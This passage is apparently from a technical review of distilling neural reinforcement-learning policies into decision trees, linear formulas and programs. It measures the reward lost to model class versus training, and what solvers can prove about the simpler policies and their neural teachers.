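In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies directly on reward and reached high returns on all the MuJoCo walking and swimming tasks. On the humanoid robot, which researchers considered one of the hardest tasks, some policies averaged more than 11,500, the highest return reported at the time. These results show that linear policies can compete with neural ones on these tasks, but they don't measure the gap between a policy and its teacher, because these policies had no teacher.

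Their method changes the whole policy at random and keeps what works. The policy is a matrix M that multiplies the list of measurements to give the forces. In each round the program draws several random matrices δ, and for each one runs an episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. It then updates M:

M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ [ r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ) ] δ

r is an episode's return, α is a step size, b is the number of random directions that the program keeps, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns. If adding δ gives a higher return than subtracting it, M moves towards δ. The best version also rescales each measurement using its average and spread, and ignores the directions that gave the lowest returns.

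A linear policy for HalfCheetah has only 17 × 6 = 102 weights. But each of the 6 forces depends on all 17 measurements, so a reader would struggle to predict a stride from the weights.

Easy tasks may also explain the result. Recht later wrote, in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that these benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. If so, they are poor evidence about real robots, where a policy has to handle physics it cannot exploit. The same doubt applies to cart-pole, where a three-node tree gets the maximum score, so the task cannot show how much reward is lost by using a simple policy.

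Linear policies trained by imitation did less well. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), they earned reasonable returns on MuJoCo tasks but were not competitive on the humanoid or the four-legged Ant within a reasonable training time. Kohler and colleagues' linear students, trained by ordinary regression on a teacher's actions, belong to the same policy class as Mania and colleagues' successful policies, so a shortfall in one of those students does not prove that the class is too weak.

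#### Weak teachers and lucky students

A tree can also appear to lose no reward because its teacher is weak. The LunarLander teacher that scored lower than its tree averaged 149, below the pass mark of 200, so the tree's higher score doesn't show that it would match a good network.

How the student is chosen also matters. Retesting a selected student on new episodes, as Kohler and colleagues did, corrects for lucky measurements, but the student is still the best of many training runs. Someone who distils a network only once should expect a worse student. Mania and colleagues, who report this variation more openly than most, trained the humanoid from 100 random starting points, and half of the runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes. But they report that a large variance remained and that learned policies often did not earn high rewards consistently.

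### Why some students beat their teachers

The LunarLander tree probably does outperform its teacher. It scored 84 points more on average, and with the spreads that Ringer and Tokic report, that difference would be about four standard errors even if each average covered only ten episodes. They suggest that the teacher had overfitted, but this is less certain. Overfitting usually means doing well on training examples and badly on new ones, but the teacher was playing new episodes of the same task it had trained on, so it is not clear what it could have overfitted to.

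The tree may instead have removed some randomness. The teacher was trained with PPO, which learns a probability for each action. If the teacher sampled its actions from these probabilities, the tree would have gained an advantage by always taking the most common action in each leaf. Running the teacher so that it always takes its most probable action would test this.

If simplicity itself helps, returns should also rise as a tree gets smaller, at least for a while. Ringer and Tokic saw this on Acrobot, where some pruned trees did better than the original. On LunarLander with continuous actions, none of the pruned trees they list matched the full one. Kohler and colleagues found that students needed a minimum level of interpretability to solve Pong, and they mention regularisation, the practice of discouraging a model from fitting accidental details of its data. However, their solution to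 Pong was a tree, and trees generally did better than small networks on the Atari games. Pong's rules may simply suit yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle.

Weltevrede and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they train a teacher on some versions of a task and measure return on others. Their students are neural networks, no simpler than the teacher. In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach a goal with its shoulder placed anywhere on a circle around the goal. Students distilled at four positions all earned a return of 1.17 at those positions. At new positions, a single student earned 0.78, while a policy that averaged the outputs of 100 students earned 0.98. Distilling at eight positions instead of four raised a single student's return at new positions to 1.11.

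They repeated the comparison in a grid world with four rooms, where the teacher earned 0.92 on the training versions and 0.74 on new ones. An average of ten students did significantly better than the teacher on new versions if the distillation data included a wide range of starting states. Collecting those states took about 12 per cent more environment steps than the teacher's training.

So distillation can improve generalisation without making the policy simpler. More varied data helped, and so did averaging several students, although an average of ten networks is harder to read than a single network. These experiments do not rule out a further benefit from small trees, but a student outperforming its teacher is weak evidence of that benefit.

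### New tracks and larger mazes

Several earlier papers had reported that policies written as short programs cope better than neural ones when conditions change. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four of them in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. One had tested NDPS, a method that uses a neural policy to guide its search for a program, in the racing simulator TORCS. The programs drove more slowly than the networks on the training tracks but finished laps on new tracks where the networks crashed.

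Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs were safer because they were slower. They trained new networks with the reward

β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original networks had β = 1. With β = 0.5, speed earns less, so the network learns to drive more cautiously.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
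|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13 finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4 finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4 finished) |

Most of the cautious networks that had learned their training track could also drive the new ones. This supports the suspicion, but speed does not explain everything. On G-Track-1 the program was faster than the cautious networks, yet it generalised in all three runs, while about a quarter of those networks failed on each new track. The cautious reward also made learning unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg.

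The gap between a proxy policy and the original network depends on the track. On Aalborg, the program's lap time is 45 per cent longer than the network's, but on Alpine-2 the program finishes while the network crashes.

In Karel, a set of grid-world puzzles, the difference between the programs and the neural networks came mostly from their inputs. The programs could sense only the cells next to the agent, while one of the neural baselines saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network the same local view as the programs, plus its own last action. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12, it solved four of the five puzzles perfectly on 100 × 100 grids. The programs, which were found by search rather than distillation, did so on two. Similarly, when a tree receives object positions and its teacher receives pixels, as in Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, any advantage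 may come from the better inputs.

On a parking task, making the spaces tighter than in training reduced the programs' success rate less than the networks', but the networks still parked successfully slightly more often. The programs' rate fell from 26 to 16 per cent, and the networks' fell from 86 to 18 per cent.

Rajabpour and colleagues propose harder tests that require a form of memory that networks struggle to learn. In their example, an agent must find its way across a large grid with few walls. A language model wrote and revised programs for the task, and after 21 rounds it arrived at breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all nearby cells before more distant ones. The program solved grids of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100, while a network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1 on both. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because breadth-first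 search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells.

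## How much of the gap comes from the model class and how much from the distillation?

A distilled tree can earn less than its network for two different reasons. Perhaps no tree of that size is good enough, or perhaps a good one exists and the training failed to find it. Let the best policy be the one with the highest expected return in the policy class, for example among all trees with at most eight leaves. The gap then splits into two terms:

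J(teacher) − J(student) = [ J(teacher) − J(best) ] + [ J(best) − J(student) ]

The first bracket is the class term, the reward lost by restricting the policy to a simple class. The second is the distillation term, the further reward lost when the training method doesn't find the best policy in that class.

The student belongs to the class and cannot beat its best member, so the distillation term is never negative. If the student outperforms its teacher, the class term must therefore be negative by at least the same amount. This can happen because imperfect training can leave the teacher worse than the best policy in the class. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree that switches connections in an electricity grid averaged a reward of 5,584 over 100 test episodes, against 4,530 for its teacher. Sampling noise aside, the class term there is −1,054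 or lower. The distillation term could still be large, because a much better tree may exist.

### An invented road

Suppose a car drives along a road of ten stretches, and its position is the only input. On each stretch it earns 10 points in the left or right lane and 9 points in a slow lane. Each stretch has one pothole, in the right lane on the first stretch, the left lane on the second, and so on alternately. Hitting a pothole costs 5 points. The teacher dodges them all and earns 100. The student may be any tree with a single test. (All these numbers are invented.)

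The best such tree takes the left lane on the first stretch and the slow lane on the other nine, which earns 10 + 81 = 91. Distillation instead finds a tree that matches the teacher on as many stretches as possible. With one test, the maximum is six out of ten, and a tree that reaches it hits four potholes and earns 80.

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Class term | 100 − 91 = 9 |
| Distillation term | 91 − 80 = 11 |
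| Gap | 100 − 80 = 20 |

Collecting states with DAgger doesn't help here, because the car passes all ten stretches whatever it does. Weighting the examples as VIPER does can't help either, because the teacher never uses the slow lane. No example has that label, so no leaf will predict it.

If the engineer has to keep to one test, training the tree on reward instead of the teacher's actions can recover the 11 points lost to distillation but not the 9 lost to the model class. Recovering those 9 requires a richer class, such as trees with nine tests, which could copy the teacher exactly.

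Now suppose the teacher is badly trained and hits the potholes on the second, fourth and sixth stretches, so that it earns 85. The distilled tree still earns 80. The gap is only 5 points, the sum of a class term of −6 and a distillation term of 11. An engineer who looked only at the gap would miss that a tree of the same size could earn 11 points more.

### Finding the best tree exactly

Measuring the two terms separately requires finding the best policy in the class. Vos and Verwer (2023) did this for small problems in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, using a method called OMDT. A Markov decision process formally describes a reinforcement learning task by its states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. OMDT needs all of these written out in full.

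The method starts from a standard way to solve such a problem without any limit on the policy. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The return is then a plain weighted sum,

Σ x(s,a) R(s,a)

where R(s,a) is the average reward for that action. The x values have to be consistent with one another, because the agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

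Σ x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

The left-hand sum runs over the actions in s, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P is the probability of moving from s′ to s. A linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints of this form, finds the best x.

OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that describe a tree. They record which measurement and threshold each node tests, which way each state turns at each node, and which action each leaf holds. A last constraint ties the tree to the visits:

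x(s,a) ≤ π(s,a) / (1 − γ)

π(s,a) is 1 if the tree sends state s to a leaf with action a, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore can't take an action that the tree doesn't choose, and where π(s,a) is 1 the limit is too high to matter. Because some variables must be whole numbers, the result is a mixed-integer linear program. A commercial solver searches for better trees and at the same time lowers an upper bound on what any tree of that size could earn. When the two meet, it has proved that its tree is the best.

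Vos and Verwer tried trees of at most three levels (up to seven tests and eight leaves) on 13 problems. They gave VIPER an exactly optimal teacher, so the class term cannot be negative. The solver proved optimality within two hours on seven problems, so the split between model class and distillation is known for those seven. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the teacher.

| Problem | States | VIPER's tree | Best tree | Class term | Distillation term |
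|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

On the seven problems where the solver finished, the class term is tiny and nearly all the lost reward comes from distillation. On the other six the solver ran out of time, but if it found a tree that beats VIPER's, the difference in score is a minimum for the distillation term. That minimum is 0.49 on a 12 × 12 frozen lake, where VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68, and 0.62 on a task where a tiger chases an antelope. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER's tree took about 20 seconds to train and scored much better than OMDT's (0.80 against 0.43).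 Vos and Verwer count 11 wins for OMDT in 13 problems, but three of those are ties at 1.00.

They attribute the shortfall to imitation. In the frozen lake task, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes, and the teacher often passes through the right-hand side of the grid. VIPER's tree used leaves on that side, although its own simpler route never went there, and too few remained to avoid the holes on the left. As in the invented road example, the teacher's route is too complicated for the tree.

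The gap in the XOR problem has a different cause. The correct action depends on whether two measurements fall on the same side of their thresholds. A small tree can represent the teacher perfectly, but neither measurement predicts that action on its own, so CART finds no good first test. The distillation term therefore includes losses from a weak tree-fitting procedure, and a better procedure could remove them while still copying the teacher.

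These problems are very small. The largest had 2,424 states and remained unsolved, while even a coarse grid for the cart-pole, with 20 values for each measurement, would have 160,000. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) went up to 7,958 states by alternating between calculating the value of each state under the current tree and finding the best tree for those fixed values. Each step has an exact solution, but the two together are guaranteed to find the best tree overall only if the class contains an optimal policy, which means the class term is zero against an optimal teacher.

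With an hour per problem, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine problems and lost on four. Starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it won five, tied one and lost three. The largest gain was from 0.05 to 0.64, on a communication protocol, but a reported improvement of 506 per cent was a rise of only 0.0005 to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues didn't run VIPER, and their OMDT scores differ from the 2023 scores (0.81 rather than 0.52 on the tiger task), so their results don't show how far VIPER's trees fall short on larger problems.

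### Learning the tree without copying a teacher

A better distillation algorithm can reduce the distillation term without changing the model class. MAVIPER, Milani and colleagues' multi-agent method, does this partly by changing how the training data is collected. When VIPER is run separately for each agent, each tree learns alongside neural teammates but later acts alongside other trees. MAVIPER collects its data with all the trees acting together. VIPER's own improvement on DAgger seems less dependable. VIPER produced much smaller trees on Pong, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports similar results from a simpler DAgger-style method when the trees are small.

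Other methods train the tree on reward instead of copying another policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) makes the tree's tests part of the task. The agent observes only a lower and an upper bound for each measurement, which start as wide as possible. It can test whether a measurement exceeds some value, which tightens a bound and incurs a small penalty, or it can act, which resets the bounds. A policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree, because each test is an internal node and each action is a leaf. A neural network can therefore learn the policy, and a short program can then extract the exact tree by following both outcomes of every test.

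Topin and colleagues tested their method, CUSTARD, on a longer version of the invented road, where staying in the safe lane earns 45 points and a perfect drive earns 50. VIPER's trees earned 46.3 with six to nine levels, and the best version of CUSTARD earned 49.2 with about ten. When they fixed the depth, CUSTARD consistently earned more because it used the safe lane when the tree was too shallow to dodge potholes. However, they designed the task to show this difference. On cart-pole, VIPER and the best version of CUSTARD both scored the full 200 with two-level trees.

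The method makes the learning problem harder because the agent must make several decisions for each action. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that this limits the method to very simple tasks.

#### Trees trained by gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments in the direction that improves the result. An ordinary tree doesn't allow this, because a small change to a threshold usually changes no action at all. Silva and colleagues therefore train a soft tree, whose tests give a probability of

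1 / (1 + exp(−α(β · x − φ)))

for one of the two branches. β is a list of weights on the measurements x, φ is a threshold, and α sets how sharp the test is. After training, they harden the tree. Each test keeps only the measurement with the largest weight and becomes a plain yes or no, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Hardening can greatly reduce a tree's return. On cart-pole the return barely changed, from 500 to 499.5, but on LunarLander it fell from 97.9 to −88. In effect, the soft tree is a teacher and the hard tree is a student with a gap of 186 points. The hard trees still beat trees cloned from the best model, which scored 66.3 on cart-pole and −280.9 on LunarLander, but Silva and colleagues did not compare them with VIPER. Vos and Verwer tried the method on their 13 problems and left it out of their analysis because it did no better than random play. Programs can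 also perform worse after hardening. In *DiPRL*, one method's relaxed program scored 0.63 on the grid-world task DoorKey, but 0.32 once it had to make definite choices.

SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, avoids hardening because the tree that acts is an ordinary one throughout training. The program treats each yes-or-no test as smooth only when it calculates the adjustments. A million training steps take less than 30 seconds on average, about as long as for a neural network. Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL's trees with trees distilled by a DAgger-style method. The sizes in the table are averages over all their tasks.

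| Task | Network | SYMPOL (51 nodes) | Distilled (60 nodes) | Distilled (292 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |

On Pendulum, the smaller distilled tree has a gap of 1,060 points. A directly trained tree of similar size recovers 928 of them, so most of the gap comes from distillation. On LunarLander, SYMPOL recovers only 140 of 438 points. The other 298 are not necessarily due to the model class, because SYMPOL may also have missed the best tree.

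In LavaGap, a grid world where the agent has to find the opening in a wall of lava, the class term is negative. On the larger version, the network scored 0.76, SYMPOL's directly trained tree 0.95 and the smaller distilled tree 0.46. The gap of 0.30 therefore combines a class term of −0.19 or lower with a distillation term of at least 0.49. On DoorKey, however, distilled and directly trained trees both scored 0.96.

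These results come from 25 episodes per method. Marton and colleagues tuned SYMPOL's settings over 60 trials and allowed its trees seven levels but limited the smaller distilled trees to five, so the comparison at equal size is only approximate.

#### Program search and recorded data

Verma and colleagues' NDPS, which produced the racing programs in the previous section, lies between copying and direct learning. Xiong and colleagues describe it as a search for a program that mimics a trained network's decisions. The network narrows an otherwise enormous search, but someone has to design a suitable programming language for each kind of task. The racing results compare the programs with networks, not with distilled policies of the same length, so they don't show whether the guided search reduces the distillation term.

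Some engineers have only a log of past behaviour, with no teacher or simulator. *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (Polenciuc, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, fits trees to such logs for three simulated robots. Each tree predicts the recorded action from the state, the time step and the return the agent should aim for. The thesis compares these trees with a set of 1,000 boosted trees trained on the same data, which averaged 76.8 on a scale where 100 is expert level.

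| Limit on the single tree | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3 levels or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| 5 levels or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| 20 levels and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| 30 levels, any number of leaves | 63.6 |

The thesis puts the readable trees at 13 to 14 per cent of the benchmark, but that figure fits only the second row; the first works out at about 10 per cent. The losses make it look as if the model class accounts for much of the gap. However, Polenciuc fitted the trees to recorded actions with CART, so they may have the same weaknesses as distilled trees. The method takes little compute, but the thesis includes no distilled tree for comparison, so it doesn't show that the method beats distillation at equal size.

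### What richer classes buy

Enlarging the model class lowers the class term or leaves it unchanged, because the old best policy is still available. The distillation term may rise, because there are more policies to search.

Soft trees, whose tests are also oblique, did better than hard trees in one experiment and worse in another. In Silva and colleagues' LunarLander experiment, the soft tree's extra freedom accounted for up to 186 points, although further training of the hard tree might reduce that difference. In Marton and colleagues' experiment on the same task, the soft tree scored −124, worse than SYMPOL's hard tree at −57, presumably because training failed to find the better policies in the richer class.

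Another option is to give each region of the state space its own simple policy, as MoËT does with trees. A reader can follow each tree, but first has to work out which one applies.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses linear formulas instead of trees. The method places centre points among the states to divide them into regions, each with its own formula. Average returns came close to the teacher's on every task except BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, where adding regions did not raise the return. LunarLander needed about 60 formulas, which contain at least 960 weights for its eight measurements and two continuous actions, not counting the centre points. Any single action is easy to compute, but few people could read the whole policy. A version that placed new regions at random needed about three times as many formulas for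 a slightly higher return.

### The choice of inputs

The policy class also depends on what the student can observe. In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, the teacher saw images and the tree saw seven extracted features. The tree's perfect score shows that the class term is zero or negative for trees with those seven features. A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would belong to a different class and would probably need an enormous number of tests to locate the ball. The teacher located the ball itself, whereas the tree relies on the feature extractor, so anyone who uses the tree has to trust the extractor too.

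Good inputs can reduce both terms. In the XOR problem, an engineer could add one input that records whether the two measurements are on the same side of their thresholds. A single test would then be enough, and CART would find it immediately. If "angle plus half the angular velocity" is an input for the cart-pole, an ordinary tree can make a slanted split. The tree becomes shorter, but the reader has to understand a more complicated measurement.

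An extra input can also make a policy harder to predict. Polenciuc's trees receive a target return, which falls during the episode as the agent collects reward, so the same state can lead to different actions. For one large tree controlling a hopping robot, lowering the initial target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut the score from 113.5 to 58.6. Even a reader who could see every test in the tree would need to know the current target, as well as the robot's state, to work out its next action.

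## What can be checked in the simpler policy, and what does that say about the original?

Programs called solvers can prove that some trees never cause a failure, and people can find certain faults by reading a tree. But these findings may not hold for the neural network that the tree came from, because the two policies usually differ in at least some states.

### How a solver checks a tree

In an ordinary decision tree, the tests on the way to a leaf mark out a box in the state space, and the leaf's action applies to the whole box. If the engineer also knows the equations of motion, f, each leaf gives a rule of the form

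if s_t is in box i, then s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_i)

where a_i is the leaf's action. To find out whether the system can reach a forbidden state within T steps, the engineer writes down these rules for every step and adds two conditions: s_0 is a permitted starting state, and at least one of the states s_1 to s_T is forbidden. If f is linear inside each box, the result is a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A solver such as Z3, which Bastani and colleagues used, then looks for values that satisfy the formula. Any values it finds describe a run that ends in failure, known as a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the tree is safe for T steps from every permitted start, provided that f describes the real system correctly.

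Another method moves whole sets of states forward in time. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with the box of all permitted starting states and cuts it wherever one of the tree's boundaries crosses it. For example, the three-node cart-pole tree pushes right if the pole's angular velocity is above zero and left otherwise. All four measurements start between −0.05 and 0.05, so the tree cuts this box in two at zero angular velocity. In the half where the tree pushes right, the push lowers the angular velocity by about 0.3, to between roughly −0.31 and −0.23. The tree therefore pushes left throughout this piece at the next step. The program repeats this for every piece and checks at each step whether any has entered the forbidden region.

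A box usually becomes slightly skewed as it moves, so the program encloses the result in a new, larger box. These boxes contain every state that the system can reach, and a few that it can't. The program's "safe" verdict therefore proves that the system is safe, but it may also report a safe system as "unsafe".

The main obstacle is the number of pieces. A tree with eight leaves could in principle cut one box into more than a billion pieces in ten steps. In practice there are far fewer, because a small box crosses few boundaries, and König and colleagues discard any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action. Their program still often ran out of memory on the cart-pole.

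### The fault in a perfect Pong player

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari Pong tree never loses, because they did not have the game's equations of motion. Instead, they wrote a toy version with a wall in place of the opponent. The ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The state consists of five numbers, which give the ball's position and velocity in two directions and the paddle's position. They trained a network that kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games. VIPER then extracted a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly.

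They wanted a proof for games of any length, and found a way to get one from a limited number of steps. Suppose the ball starts anywhere in the upper half of the screen, with a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step. A trip down and back covers at most twice the screen's height, so it takes at most 40 steps. If the solver can prove that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, then it is back in a permitted starting state, and the same proof applies to the next trip. (The published formula joins the rules for the different boxes with "or", which would leave the next state unconstrained. It needs "and".)

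Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The tree has only 15 tests, but the fault appears over a sequence of moves, so a person who read the tests one at a time could easily overlook it.

The network did not miss the ball from this start, so the distillation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network would fail from another start.

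They repaired the system in two alternative ways. In the first, they examined the counterexample by hand, found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. In the second, they left the tree unchanged and made the paddle one unit longer. After each repair they ran the solver again, and it proved that the tree never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

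### Ten steps of cart-pole, and two hundred

Bastani and colleagues had no such repeating argument for the cart-pole. They considered a tree that moves the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that, from any permitted starting state, the pole stays up for the first ten steps, which last a fifth of a second in the standard version of the task.

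König and colleagues show that a policy can pass a ten-step check and still fail later. They trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, the direct training method described earlier, and chose three of each that averaged at least 490 points out of 500. The program proved all six safe for ten steps but could not prove any of them safe for 200. In one case the guarantee ended after 27 steps. Some of the failed proofs may reflect false alarms or the memory limit, but for two of the VIPER trees they found episodes in which the pole fell or the cart left the track before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

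These trees are not the one that Bastani and colleagues verified, so the 2018 proof still holds for its ten steps.

König and colleagues also automate the repair. When the program finds a set of states that leads to failure, it traces the set back ten steps, to states from which the tree may still be able to recover. Half of the new training episodes start from these earlier states. On the cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, while extra training from ordinary starts raised it to at least 85. No tree was proved safe for 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the program ran out of memory. The average return fell from 496 to 423, probably because the new training episodes stopped at step 200, while the return is measured over 500 steps.

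On MountainCar with continuous actions, the aim was to prove that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. The method succeeded in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 with ordinary starts, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. Repairing a distilled tree in this way may make its proxy-policy gap larger or smaller, so an engineer should measure the gap again after the repair.

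### Perfect reward without stability

Engineers often want a controller to be stable, meaning that the system returns to its target after a small disturbance and settles there. Bastani and colleagues tried to verify this for a decision tree trained to keep the pole up in the cart-pole task. The tree and its neural teacher both scored the full 200 points, but neither was stable. The reward requires only that the pole stay above a certain height, so a policy can earn full reward while the cart drifts or the pole keeps rocking. A policy that always pushes left or right with full force also cannot hold the cart still.

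Bastani and colleagues replaced the teacher network with a classical controller that they calculated from the equations of motion, because a better copy of the network would not have helped. They also let the student apply any force up to a limit. VIPER then extracted a tree with one test and a linear formula at each of its two leaves.

The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else nearby, and always falling as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If such a function exists on a region that the system cannot leave, every run that starts there must settle at the target. The search for one took 3.9 seconds, and the proven region includes all states in which every measurement is within 0.03 of zero. That box covers only 13 per cent of the standard task's starting states, although the proven region extends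 beyond it. The proof applies only to the single linear formula in the leaf that contains the target.

### How far network verification has come

In 2018, faster checking was a strong reason to replace a network with a tree. Bastani and colleagues timed how long it took to measure the robustness of each, meaning how far the measurements can change before the policy switches to another action. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of measurement values, so a program can find the nearest box with a different action and measure the distance to it. This took just under 3 seconds per state for their 769-node Atari Pong tree. On a network, Reluplex, then a leading verifier, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They had trained this network on the extracted measurements, whereas the tree's teacher was a different network that worked from images.

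Network verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, within the time limits. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. One set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, 45 networks of 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

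The 94 per cent is not a success rate for policies, because the entrants vote on which problems to include and many of these concern image classifiers. Most of the problems also cover only a single decision, testing whether the network can produce a given output from a given range of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that methods of this kind cannot analyse what happens when a policy acts repeatedly and each action changes the next input. It adds that verifying networks made of linear pieces is NP-hard, so the work can grow exponentially in the worst case.

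A direct check over T steps needs T copies of the network in one formula, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that this can make the problem intractable. The alternative is to check a few steps at a time and enclose the reachable states in a box after each stage, but the boxes may grow too large to prove anything.

Some of the competition's problems avoid the long formula with the same kind of argument as in toy Pong. In one set, the task is to prove that a system in a certain region of safe states will still be there after one step, which guarantees safety for any number of steps. The control tasks in this set have two to six measurements, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. Another set concerns the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no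 way to verify the stability of a neural policy except by enumerating states. The quadrotor problem is still simplified, because it replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network that the tools could handle.

So an engineer no longer has to replace a small network to prove something about it. It is less clear which kind of policy is easier to verify over many steps. The best cart-pole proofs for trees stop well short of 200 steps, and none of these works runs current tools on both a network and the tree distilled from it. Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list eight that gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one such case. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

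### When a proof covers the teacher

A proof about the student also holds for the teacher if the two choose the same action in every state that the student can reach from a permitted start. Starting from the same state, both then take the same actions and reach the same states throughout the episode. Disagreement elsewhere doesn't matter. A fidelity of 99.9 per cent is not enough, because the remaining 0.1 per cent may include a state where the teacher fails.

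An engineer could check one leaf at a time whether the tree and the network agree. For each leaf, a network verifier would search the leaf's box for a state where the network outputs a different action from the leaf's. A tree with 16 leaves needs 16 checks, and each is the kind of single-decision problem that current tools handle best. If the verifier finds no disagreement in any box, the two policies are identical, and everything proved about the tree is also true of the network.

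A small distilled tree will almost always fail this test. Its decision boundaries run parallel to the axes, while a network's usually slant or bend, so the two policies take different actions in strips along the boundaries. The engineer could still try to prove that the system stays safe whichever of the two actions it takes in those strips. This proof would cover both policies, but it is harder to obtain because it must also cover sequences that mix their actions in ways neither policy would produce.

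*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* builds trees that are equivalent to the network, so a proof about the tree also applies to the network. But an equivalent tree has to reproduce every bend in the network's boundaries, so it generally cannot be as short as a tree that only approximates them.

An engineer who runs the tree instead of the network needs none of this. The toy Pong proof is useful to that engineer even though nobody knows whether the network ever loses.

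### Faults found by reading

A reader can find some faults without a solver, because a readable policy shows which measurements it uses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) built agents that first turn the screen into a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to a paddle, and then use the list to choose an action. In Pong, the agents' decisions depended on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is nearly as good a guide as the ball's position, and an agent can score highly by following it.

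Ordinary neural agents had learned the same shortcut. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, a network that had played very well could no longer catch the ball. Heat maps showing which parts of the screen influenced the network had made the basis for its moves look sound. Removing the opponent's paddle from the list of inputs and retraining was a simple fix for the readable agents.

The Atari Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted could not have revealed this problem. Its inputs describe only the ball and the player's own paddle, so it cannot depend on the opponent even if its teacher does. Someone who read the tree as an explanation would conclude that the teacher follows the ball, and might be wrong. The tree's perfect score would not reveal the mistake, because it shows only that the ball and the player's paddle are enough information to play well. When a student's inputs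 differ from its teacher's, finding no fault in the student is therefore weak evidence that the teacher has none.

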